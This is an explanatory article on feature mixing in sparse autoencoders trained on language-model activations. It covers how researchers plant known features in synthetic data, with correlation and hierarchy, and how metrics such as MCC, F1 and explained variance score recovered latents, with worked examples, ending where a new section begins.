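# Feature mixing in sparse autoencoders and how it is measured with planted features

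## What should a sparse autoencoder recover, and how are known features planted?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the larger network computes for a piece of input, such as a word. The SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, hope that each entry stands for one concept. They use these dictionaries to read a model's activations and sometimes to alter them.

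Dictionary entries in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often blend several concepts, or miss some instances of the one concept they represent. It is hard to measure how often this happens in a language model because nobody has a list of the concepts the model uses. So researchers also work with artificial activations. They choose a set of directions, add them in random combinations, train an SAE on the sums, and check which directions it recovers.

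### Why single neurons are hard to read

In image classifiers, a single neuron sometimes represents roughly one concept. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to early neurons in the InceptionV1 network that clearly detect curves. It reports that such neurons are rare in large language models, where the typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies.

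A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several concepts, for at least two reasons. First, a neuron is one coordinate of the activation, and training need not align concepts with coordinates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that a single coordinate can cut across several meaningful directions. Rotating the axes would fix this if it were the only cause. Second, a network with more concepts than neurons cannot represent each concept with its own neuron. Rotation doesn't help with this crowding, because a d-dimensional space has only d perpendicular axes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also treats crowding as one cause among several.

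If neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the usual replacement. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present, each multiplied by how strongly it is present:

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each f is a direction, and each c is a strength, which is zero when the concept is absent. Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims: activations decompose into parts that we can understand independently, and those parts are directions. Only the last step, from concepts to activation, has to be linear. For example, whether a text is about Canada can be an arbitrarily complicated function of its words.

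The best-known evidence that concepts are directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The way networks are built is another reason to expect directions. Layers mostly multiply and add, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while a concept in a more complicated form would take several. Neither point shows that every concept is a direction, and there are known exceptions, which bear on how far toy results carry over to language models.

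From here on, a feature is a concept that a network represents as a direction, though this definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards the third, which they concede is slightly circular: a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron for. They want the definition to separate "cat" and "car", which are features, from "cat plus car", which is a mixture. This distinction matters a great deal for SAEs. Researchers have no definitive way to check it in a language model, but in a toy model they can check it against their own list of features.

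### Superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also appears slightly active, which is called interference.

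Elhage and colleagues showed this tradeoff in a small network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

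In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones, −1 for opposite ones) is 0.31. Corners that are not neighbours have a cosine similarity of −0.81. When one feature is on at strength 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the other two have readings of −0.81. The output layer in this experiment subtracts a little from each reading and sets anything negative to zero, which removes these false readings. But when two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the feature between them, which is off, has a reading of 0.62, so the network restores the wrong feature.

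So superposition helps only when such coincidences are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives two conditions for it, sparsity and a tolerance for some interference, and infers that rare features are the natural candidates, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the original feature directions from the activations alone.

### The autoencoder

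An SAE takes an activation x with d numbers, computes a longer list a with h numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the two steps as

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each of the h entries of a is a latent, and h is the width of the SAE. The SAE first subtracts the decoder bias b_dec, which represents the average input. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and multiplying it by the centered input measures how far that input points along each row. The encoder bias b_enc shifts each value up or down, which sets how large it must be before the latent fires. The function σ then sets low values to zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the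 sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus b_dec.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty) + α · (auxiliary loss)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents. The third, which some SAEs lack, revives dead latents, which have stopped firing on any input. None of the terms refers to concepts. The method relies on the assumption that the sparse description of the activations with the lowest loss is also the one in terms of the network's features. Most problems with SAEs occur because some other description has a lower loss.

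The sparsity of an SAE is its L0, the average number of latents that fire per input. Four mechanisms for controlling it are in common use:

- L1 adds the sum of the latent activations to the loss, multiplied by λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents firing.
- TopK has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest latent activations for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest k × b activations across a batch of b inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another as long as the average is k.
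- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold τ, passes a reading through unchanged if it exceeds τ and outputs zero otherwise, and trains the thresholds under a penalty on the number of firing latents.

With TopK and BatchTopK, the researcher sets L0 directly; with L1 and JumpReLU, L0 depends on the choice of λ. L1 also has the known side effect of shrinking activations, because its penalty grows with activation strength. Suppose a single latent should have activation a = 1 and λ is 0.2. The loss (1 − a)² + 0.2a is smallest at a = 0.9, so the activation is 10% too low even when the latent's direction is exactly right. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU mostly avoid this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. The two are closely related, since a BatchTopK SAE becomes a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold after training.

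Another common design choice in toy experiments is whether to tie the SAE's encoder and decoder weights. A tied SAE uses the same direction for a latent in both (W_enc is the transpose of W_dec), whereas a latent in an ordinary, untied SAE can fire on one pattern and write another.

### Features and latents

Early papers used "feature" both for the concept in the network and for the unit in the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use separate terms, which makes the subject easier to follow. They call the concept a feature, whether it comes from the network under study or was planted by a researcher, and they call the SAE's unit a latent. The aim is to find out whether the latents match the features.

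We can then define exactly what an SAE should recover. Each feature should have one latent that fires if and only if the feature is active, and that latent's decoder direction should equal the feature's direction.

Feature mixing is one departure from this, in which the encoder or decoder direction of a latent contains components of more than one feature. For example, a latent might write "dog" plus a portion of "animal". The added component can also be negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the example of a latent for French poetry with a negative component of Harry Potter to illustrate mixing between concepts that tend to exclude one another. Negative components are odder than positive ones because there may be no such concept as the opposite of Harry Potter.

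A broken latent is any latent that does not match a single true feature one to one, whatever the cause. The term dates from December 2024, in work on toy models where the SAE had more or fewer latents than features. It covers more than mixing. For example, if two latents both point exactly along "dog", neither mixes features, but the match is no longer one to one.

### Building activations from chosen features

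In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example of what a toy model should imitate, a language model's activation at the word "Canada" might be the sum of the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few others. The recipe builds the same kind of sum from features identified only by an index, with no meaning attached.

To plant features, the researcher first chooses a direction for each one, represented by a vector of length 1. With fewer features than dimensions, the directions can be exactly perpendicular. Many small experiments use perpendicular directions so that, if the SAE still mixes features, superposition (overlap between the directions) cannot be the cause. With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a toolkit for making such data at scale, draws each direction at random and rescales it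 to length 1. An optional optimisation step then pushes the directions further apart. The typical cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d, which is 0.22 in 20 dimensions and 0.036 in 768, so random directions are close to perpendicular only in a large space. Researchers can introduce superposition into a small model by reducing the number of dimensions below the number of features. One variant of the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, puts 50 features into 40 dimensions.

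Next, each feature gets a firing probability p, the share of inputs on which it is active. The probabilities can be equal, or they can decrease from common to rare features, as word frequencies do.

Each active feature also has a magnitude, which is how strongly it appears. Magnitudes are usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero. Varying the magnitude makes a latent's task harder, because its activation must track the feature's strength as well as its presence.

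The activation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its magnitude, plus an optional constant vector. Researchers can repeat the draw to generate as much data as they need. The SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* train on 15 million samples generated this way, without a language model.

Data with planted features satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction. The hypothesis may hold only partly in a language model, so an SAE that finds every planted feature might still fail there. Failure on planted features is more informative, because an SAE design that fails when the hypothesis holds is unlikely to work when it may not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call their benchmark, a model with 16,384 planted features, a lower-bound test.

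### Planting correlation and hierarchy

If every feature fires independently, the data are easy and not much like language, where "country" and "North America" occur together more often than they would by chance. The standard way to plant a correlation is to use correlated Gaussian draws to decide which features fire.

For each input, the researcher draws one number per feature from a joint normal distribution. Each number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the researcher chooses the matrix of correlations between them. Feature i fires if its number exceeds the threshold Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, so it fires with probability pᵢ. For pᵢ = 0.4, the threshold is about 0.25.

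The method is convenient because the threshold alone sets how often a feature fires, and the matrix alone sets which features fire together. However, the firings are less strongly correlated than the normal draws behind them. For example, two independent features with p = 0.4 fire together on 16% of inputs. If their normal draws have a correlation of 0.4, they fire together on about 22% of inputs, and the correlation between the firings is about 0.26. Comparing correlation strengths across papers therefore requires knowing which of the two correlations each paper reports.

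Sampling from a full matrix of pairwise correlations takes too much computation when there are thousands of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead build each feature's draw from a few shared random factors plus one specific to that feature. Features that load on the same shared factor are correlated, and the computation grows linearly with the number of features instead of quadratically.

Hierarchy is a stricter relation, in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does, though the parent can fire alone. A golden retriever is always a dog and a dog is always an animal, but the reverse isn't true. To plant a hierarchy, the researcher arranges features in trees, samples them as before, and then sets a child's magnitude to zero on every input where its parent is inactive.

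Because a child feature can fire only when its parent does, it fires less often than its sampling probability p. A child with p = 0.4 under a parent with p = 0.4 fires on only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of inputs. To make a child fire at an intended rate, which cannot exceed the parent's, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso divide that rate by the parent's rate to get the child's sampling probability. A child meant to fire on 20% of inputs under a parent that fires on 40% is therefore sampled at 50%.

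They also allow siblings to exclude each other, since an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. When two siblings would fire at once, a random choice keeps one and zeroes the other. This also makes each sibling fire less often. If "dog" and "bird" would each fire on half of the inputs with an animal in them, exclusion reduces each to 37.5%. The toolkit's correction raises the sampling rate from 50% to 75%, so that each fires on about 47% of those inputs. The two researchers describe this correction as approximate. A last option scales a child's magnitude with its parent's, so that a strongly active "dog" comes with a strongly active "golden retriever".

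### Two activations by hand

The true L0 is the average number of planted features active per input. It equals the sum of the features' actual firing rates, and correlation doesn't change it because correlation only affects which features fire together. The true L0 is the natural reference for the SAE's L0, which can be too high or too low.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso begin with about the smallest model that is still informative: five perpendicular features, f₀ to f₄, in 20 dimensions, each with a firing probability of 0.4. The true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. Their version correlates f₀ with each of the other four; in the illustration below all five are independent, and the directions and magnitudes are chosen for easy arithmetic. Let the first four directions occupy the first four coordinates and the fifth the next four, with zeros everywhere else:

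- f₀ = (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0, …)
- f₁ = (½, −½, ½, −½, 0, 0, 0, 0, …)
- f₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½, 0, 0, 0, 0, …)
- f₃ = (½, −½, −½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0, …)
- f₄ = (0, 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, ½, ½, …)

The planted feature directions each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. A feature fires when its draw from a normal distribution exceeds 0.25. Feature magnitudes have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2.

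| | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample A, normal draw | 0.91 | −0.40 | 0.62 | −1.30 | 0.10 |
| Sample A, magnitude | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample B, normal draw | 0.35 | 1.10 | −0.75 | −0.20 | 0.48 |
| Sample B, magnitude | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Sample A is 1.2f₀ + 0.8f₂, which comes to (1.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, …). Sample B is 1.0f₀ + 1.2f₁ + 0.8f₄, which comes to (1.1, −0.1, 1.1, −0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …). The SAE receives only these two lists of 20 numbers.

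The first coordinate is 1.0 in one sample and 1.1 in the other. Features f₀ and f₂ produce it in sample A, and f₀ and f₁ produce it in sample B. Treated as a neuron, this coordinate is polysemantic because of the misaligned-axes problem alone, since there are only five features in 20 dimensions and no superposition.

Because the features are known, the researcher can also construct the ground-truth SAE. It has one latent per feature, uses the planted directions as both encoder and decoder directions, and sets its biases to zero. On sample A, its first latent is ½(1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 1.2, its third is ½(1.0 + 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the other three are zero. These match the planted magnitudes, and the reconstruction is exact. Under superposition, each latent also picks up interference from overlapping features, so even the ground-truth SAE has some reconstruction error.

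The ground-truth SAE is mainly useful as a baseline. A researcher can compare its loss with that of a trained SAE on the same data. If the trained SAE has broken latents but a lower loss, the problem is in the objective, and longer training will not help.

Sample B shows how that might happen. Three features are active, one more than the average. An SAE limited to two latents per input has to leave one out, and the ground-truth SAE has the lowest error when it drops f₄, at a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. With five independent features, each active with probability 0.4, exactly two are active on only 35% of inputs and more than two on 32%. A TopK SAE with k = 2 therefore has too few latents for nearly a third of inputs, even though its L0 matches the true L0. BatchTopK can use three latents on one input and one on the next, which is one reason it suits toy experiments.

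### Where the method came from

Sparse dictionary learning addressed this problem before interpretability research did. The field goes back to work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field in the 1990s, and its aim is to find the unknown elements whose sparse sums make up the data. Its standard test data is built from planted elements, with a coin flip deciding whether each element is present and a normal draw setting its coefficient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their generator as an extension of that model. The field also produced theorems on when a sparse decomposition is unique. One of them, by David Donoho and Michael Elad in 2003, guarantees uniqueness when the number of elements active at once is below a limit, which falls as the elements overlap more.

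Elhage and colleagues brought planted features into the study of neural networks in September 2022, to see how training arranges features in a space with fewer dimensions. Their features were the coordinates of an input vector, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress the vector and reconstruct it, which left training to determine each feature's direction in the smaller space. A purely linear network with five dimensions stored the five most important of 20 features, however sparse they were. With a ReLU at the output and sparse features, it stored more than five.

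Later that year Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the research company Conjecture, planted the directions as well, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active per sample and some features more frequent than others. They planted correlation more loosely than the thresholding now in use does. Correlated normal draws set each feature's probability of firing, and a separate coin flip for each feature then decided whether it fired. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the directions, which slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well without finding the features behind them. It did so over a roughly tenfold range of penalty strengths, and it still found nearly all the features with up to eight times as many latents as features.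 *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy result with public code and noted that the original technique had struggled on real models.

The experiment matters historically because it made the approach look workable, but it is weak evidence about broken latents. Its score counted only the latent that best matched each planted feature, so a dictionary with hundreds of extra broken latents could still score close to perfect.

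## How is a latent scored against the planted features?

Conjecture scored its dictionary with a single number that summarises a table of cosine similarities between latent directions and planted feature directions. The table has one row per latent and one column per planted feature. If the SAE has recovered every planted feature, each row and each column contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The order of the rows is arbitrary because training can put any feature in any latent.

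An untied SAE needs two such tables. The encoder table shows which features push a latent towards or away from firing, and the decoder table shows what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. In a tied SAE the two tables are identical.

### Reading the tables

The table below shows the common outcomes for two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂. In the absorption and hedging rows, f₁ is the parent and f₂ is the child.

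| Latent | Encoder, f₁ | Encoder, f₂ | Decoder, f₁ | Decoder, f₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean match to f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Composite of f₁ and f₂ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Absorption: the parent's latent | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorption: the child's latent | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hedging | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Duplicate latents appear as two rows that both look like a clean match to the same feature. Dead latents have no typical row because their directions are whatever training left behind, so the table also needs a column of firing rates to identify them.

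*Broken Latents*, the December 2024 work that introduced that term, found several of these patterns in a single experiment. It trained an untied SAE with eight latents on four perpendicular features, each firing independently on 20% of inputs. Ideally, four latents would match the features and the other four would die, but only two died. One latent duplicated another, and a composite latent fired when features 0 and 1 were on together, while the separate latents for those two features stayed silent.

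In absorption, the encoder and decoder tables show faults in different latents. Suppose the parent's latent has the encoder direction f₁ − f₂, up to scale. Its reading is 1 when f₁ is on alone and 0 when both features are on at strength 1, so it doesn't fire when the child is present. Its decoder row still matches the parent's direction exactly. The child's latent fires at the right times, but its decoder row contains some of the parent's direction as well as the child's. The decoder table alone would therefore show the fault in the child's latent but not the one in the parent's.

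Hedging produces the same pattern in both tables. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, where f₂ fired on 20% of the inputs that contained f₁ and on no others. The latent's cosine with f₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with f₁ in both the encoder and the decoder. If the latent contains only these two features, that ratio gives the cosines of 0.97 and 0.24 in the table. When the two features tended to exclude each other, the latent's cosine with f₂ was negative.

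Composites and hedged latents both mix features symmetrically, so a single row may not be enough to tell them apart. The other rows help because a composite's components usually have their own latents, whereas a hedged-in feature does not.

Cosine tables also omit information such as the encoder bias. Before the bias is added, the composite latent above has a value of 0.71 when one of its features is on and 1.41 when both are. It fires only on the pair if the bias is −1 and on either feature if the bias is 0, but its cosines are the same in both cases. A row for the decoder bias is also useful. When Chanin and colleagues made their two features independent, the single latent matched f₁ cleanly, but the decoder bias contained f₂ at a strength of 0.2, equal to f₂'s firing rate.

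Under superposition, small nonzero entries don't necessarily mean that a latent mixes features. In one variant of the experiments in *Broken Latents*, 20 features share 19 dimensions, and their directions have cosines of ±0.05 with one another. A latent that matches one feature exactly therefore still has entries of ±0.05 for all the others. A high cosine also shows only that two directions agree, not that the direction has a causal role in a language model.

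### Scores for directions

With thousands of features nobody can read the table, so researchers average it. Conjecture's score, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), takes the best cosine that any latent achieves for each planted feature and averages over the N features:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wⱼ, fᵢ)

Here wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. Taking the maximum makes the score independent of the order of the rows, and it works for any number of latents. Its known weakness is that surplus latents don't affect the score. One latent can also be the best match for several features. Take three perpendicular features and three latents: a composite of f₁ and f₂, and two copies of f₃. The composite is the best match for both f₁ and f₂, at 0.71 each, so the MMCS is 0.80 even though f₃ is the only feature the SAE recovers.

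Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a stricter score, which they take from the literature on independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to be paired with only one feature and each feature with only one latent:

MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(wⱼ, fᵢ)|, with n = min(h, N)

The sum is over the n pairs of a one-to-one pairing, and the maximum is over all such pairings. The dictionary with the composite now scores 0.57, because one of the copies of f₃ has to be paired with a feature it doesn't resemble.

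The best pairing of latents with features has the highest total cosine, and choosing the highest individual cosine first can miss it. Suppose latent 1 has cosines of 0.75 and 0.65 with two features, and latent 2 has 0.70 and 0.10. Choosing the highest cosine first pairs latent 1 with the first feature and leaves latent 2 with 0.10, for a total of 0.85. The other pairing totals 1.35. With 20 latents and 20 features, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, too many to try one by one. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all.

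Like MMCS, MCC leaves out surplus latents. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on 80 planted features and got an MCC of 0.95, but that average excludes half of the latents. Two such SAEs, trained from different random starting points, matched each other less well, scoring 0.77 by the same formula in a comparison that needs no planted features. When there are fewer latents than features, MCC leaves out the unmatched features instead. Song and colleagues also trained SAEs with 80 latents on 800 features and got an MCC of 0.75, which excludes 720 of the features.

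Cosine similarity also drops only slightly when a latent mixes in a little of another feature. If a unit-length latent has a component c along a feature perpendicular to its own, its cosine with its own feature is at most √(1 − c²). A component of 0.24 lowers this maximum from 1 to 0.97, and a component of 0.6 lowers it to 0.8. An SAE in which every latent is hedged as in the table above would have an MCC of 0.97. Because the MCC is an average, it is also the same for an SAE whose latents all match at 0.9 as for one in which nine out of ten match perfectly and the tenth matches nothing.

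The score expected by chance is above zero and depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 768-dimensional benchmark, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, so a random direction would match its best feature about that well. Features are much more crowded in small models. In one experiment by Song and colleagues, with 16 features in eight dimensions, a TopK SAE reached an MCC of 0.97 and an SAE with an L1 penalty reached 0.63. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 there, so the 0.63 is close to chance, although it could be mistaken for partial recovery.

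The absolute value in the formula counts a latent that points directly away from a feature as a perfect match. This makes sense in independent component analysis, where the sign of a recovered signal is arbitrary, but less so for an SAE, whose latent activations are never negative.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score for duplication. Uniqueness takes the best-matching feature of each latent, counts the distinct features on that list and divides by the width:

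uniqueness = (number of distinct best-matching features) / h

A value of 1 means that no two latents have the same best match, even if the matches are poor. If each of 4,096 latents were matched at random to one of the benchmark's 16,384 features, about 88% of the matches would be distinct. When an SAE has more latents than features, uniqueness cannot exceed N/h, so the ideal outcome in the eight-latent experiment, with four clean latents and four dead ones, would score 0.5.

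### Scores for firing

MMCS, MCC and uniqueness use only the decoder, so an SAE with a perfect decoder would score just as well if its latents fired at the wrong times. As an extreme control in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Shuffling doesn't change the set of directions, so the MCC stays exactly the same, even though each latent now writes something unrelated to what it detects.

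To score the encoder, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature that best matches its decoder direction. The latent predicts "on" whenever its activation is above zero, and the researcher knows whether the feature really was on. Each input then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), where both are on; false positives (FP), where only the latent is; false negatives (FN), where only the feature is; and inputs where both are off. From these come

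precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is high only when both are high. Accuracy would be misleading for rare features, because a latent that never fires is 99% accurate on a feature that appears on 1% of inputs, even though its recall and F1 are zero.

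Low recall with high precision typically indicates absorption, where the parent's latent fires only when the parent feature is present but systematically misses some of those cases. Low precision means the latent also fires when its feature is absent. F1 alone doesn't distinguish these faults, so it helps to report precision and recall alongside it.

F1 and MCC can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the spread of feature magnitudes in their benchmark, MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE they tested. In their explanation, a wide spread makes a feature's direction easier to find but makes its weakest appearances hard to tell from interference. Chanin found a similar split when he varied L0. On most architectures, F1 peaked and then declined as more latents fired, while MCC stayed high. He treats both as valid measures of different qualities, which seems right,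 since MCC is relevant to learning what directions a network uses and F1 to monitoring a concept.

F1 has gaps too, and one is that it can miss partial absorption. It reduces activations to on or off, so it counts a latent that fires too weakly as a full success. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that when the magnitudes of parent and child vary relative to each other, the parent's latent sometimes doesn't fire and sometimes fires only weakly.

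Another problem is that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average F1 over latents, which leaves out any feature that no latent represents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) averages over features instead. It pairs latents and features one to one, using only positive cosines, and reports a separate average for the rarest quarter of the features. Averaging over features seems the better default for checking whether an SAE found every feature.

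The score also depends on which feature a latent is matched to. If the latent's decoder direction mixes two features about equally, it can be matched to either one, and its F1 may change completely as a result. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) avoids this by picking the latent with the highest F1 for each human-annotated concept. This method works on real data that has labels but no known feature directions, though it tends to inflate the SAE's score because the best of thousands of latents will fit a rare label partly by luck.

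*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares encoder and decoder without using activations. It pairs the latents of two trained SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and reports how often the two pairings agree. If planted features replaced the second SAE, this method would detect the shuffled decoder but not the absorption in the table above, because the parent's latent is still the best available match for the parent by both encoder and decoder direction.

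Researchers also count dead latents, and the count depends on how much test data they use. If a feature appears on average once in a million inputs, its latent has a 37% chance of never firing in a test of a million inputs, even if it works perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the "dead" latents in their SAEs did fire, but very rarely. A dead latent is wasted capacity in an SAE with fewer latents than features, but it may be the correct result in one with more latents than features.

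### Explained variance

The most commonly reported score doesn't involve the planted features at all. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E stands for the average over inputs. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than predicting the average.

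An SAE can explain most of the variance in its inputs while recovering almost none of the planted features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active per input. Each SAE had the correct width and L0. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a design that also trains the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own) explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE.

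A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the data were not too crowded for the features to be recovered. When the features had unequal frequencies, explained variance did not show which SAE was better. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

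Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs on their own benchmark. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. A trained SAE that explains more variance than the ground-truth SAE with the same number of active latents is therefore suspect.

### Measuring the mixing itself

Mixing lowers MCC only slightly and may not change F1 at all. In the case of the single hedged latent described earlier, the child feature f₂ never appears without f₁, so adding some f₂ to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire on any new inputs. Precision, recall and uniqueness are all 1 and MCC is 0.97, even though the latent is a mixture.

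The direct measure of contamination by a feature f_c is the average cosine between f_c and the latents whose best match is some other feature, taken from the f_c column of the table. When the features are perpendicular, an average of zero means no contamination. Under superposition, the right baseline is the ground-truth SAE's average.

This works best when the experiment has an obvious candidate for the contaminating feature, such as one that correlates with all the others. Otherwise, the researcher has to compute the average for every feature. Positive and negative contamination can cancel, so absolute values are safer when the correlations have mixed signs. Doing the calculation separately for the encoder and decoder is also useful, since absorption puts the parent into the child's decoder only, while hedging contaminates both.

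### One dictionary, all the scores

Take three perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when active. Feature f₁ is on for half of all inputs, and f₂ fires only with f₁, in 20% of f₁'s cases. Feature f₃ fires independently on 10% of inputs. The SAE has three latents and biases of zero:

- l₁ writes f₁ but is silent when f₂ fires.
- l₂ writes 0.6f₁ + 0.8f₂ and fires exactly when f₂ does.
- l₃ writes f₃ and fires exactly when f₃ does.

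This is an example of absorption. The best one-to-one pairing has cosines of 1, 0.8 and 1, so MCC is 2.8/3 = 0.933. Each latent has a different best match, so uniqueness is 1. l₁ fires on only 80% of f₁'s appearances, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.889. The other two latents detect their features perfectly, which brings the mean F1 to 0.963. Reconstruction is nearly perfect. On an input with both f₁ and f₂, the best activation for l₂ is 1.4, which leaves a squared error of 0.04.

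If we replace l₃ with a copy of l₁, so that the two copies together write f₁, no latent represents f₃ any more.

| Score | Absorption only | Absorption, f₃ lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMCS | 0.933 | 0.600 |
| MCC | 0.933 | 0.600 |
| Uniqueness | 1 | 0.667 |
| Mean precision | 1 | 1 |
| Mean recall | 0.933 | 0.867 |
| Mean F1 over latents | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| Explained variance | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Dead latents | 0 | 0 |
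| Mean decoder cosine with f₁, latents for other features | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The SAE has lost a third of its features, but mean F1 has fallen by less than 0.04 because it is averaged over latents. The copy of l₁ still detects f₁ fairly well, and f₃ has no latent whose score could lower the mean. If F1 were averaged over features instead, with zero for a feature that has no match, it would fall to 0.63.

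Explained variance falls as much as it does here because f₃ is fairly common. Losing a rarer feature lowers it less. If f₃ appeared on 1% of inputs, losing it would lower explained variance from 0.99 to 0.96.

MCC detects the missing feature, but it doesn't measure whether a latent fires when its feature is present. Suppose f₂ accompanied f₁ in 90% of f₁'s appearances instead of 20%. In the first dictionary, l₁ would then miss 90% of f₁'s appearances, and its F1 would drop to 0.18. MCC would still be 0.933 because the decoder directions would be the same.

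MCC should be reported with recall and precision, and mean F1 over latents should be reported with either uniqueness or an average over features. Neither combination is enough to rule out hedging, so the results should also include the contamination cosine for both the encoder and the decoder. When the width differs from the number of features, they should include the number of unmatched latents or features too. Explained variance can't replace any of these measures. For a model with five or ten features, it is simpler to print the encoder and decoder cosine tables with the firing rates and recall of each latent.

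## Why does an autoencoder with enough latents still split and fuse features?

Even with a latent for every planted feature, an SAE can lower its loss by learning a different dictionary. The loss falls because the code is sparser, which is possible whenever two features fire on the same input.

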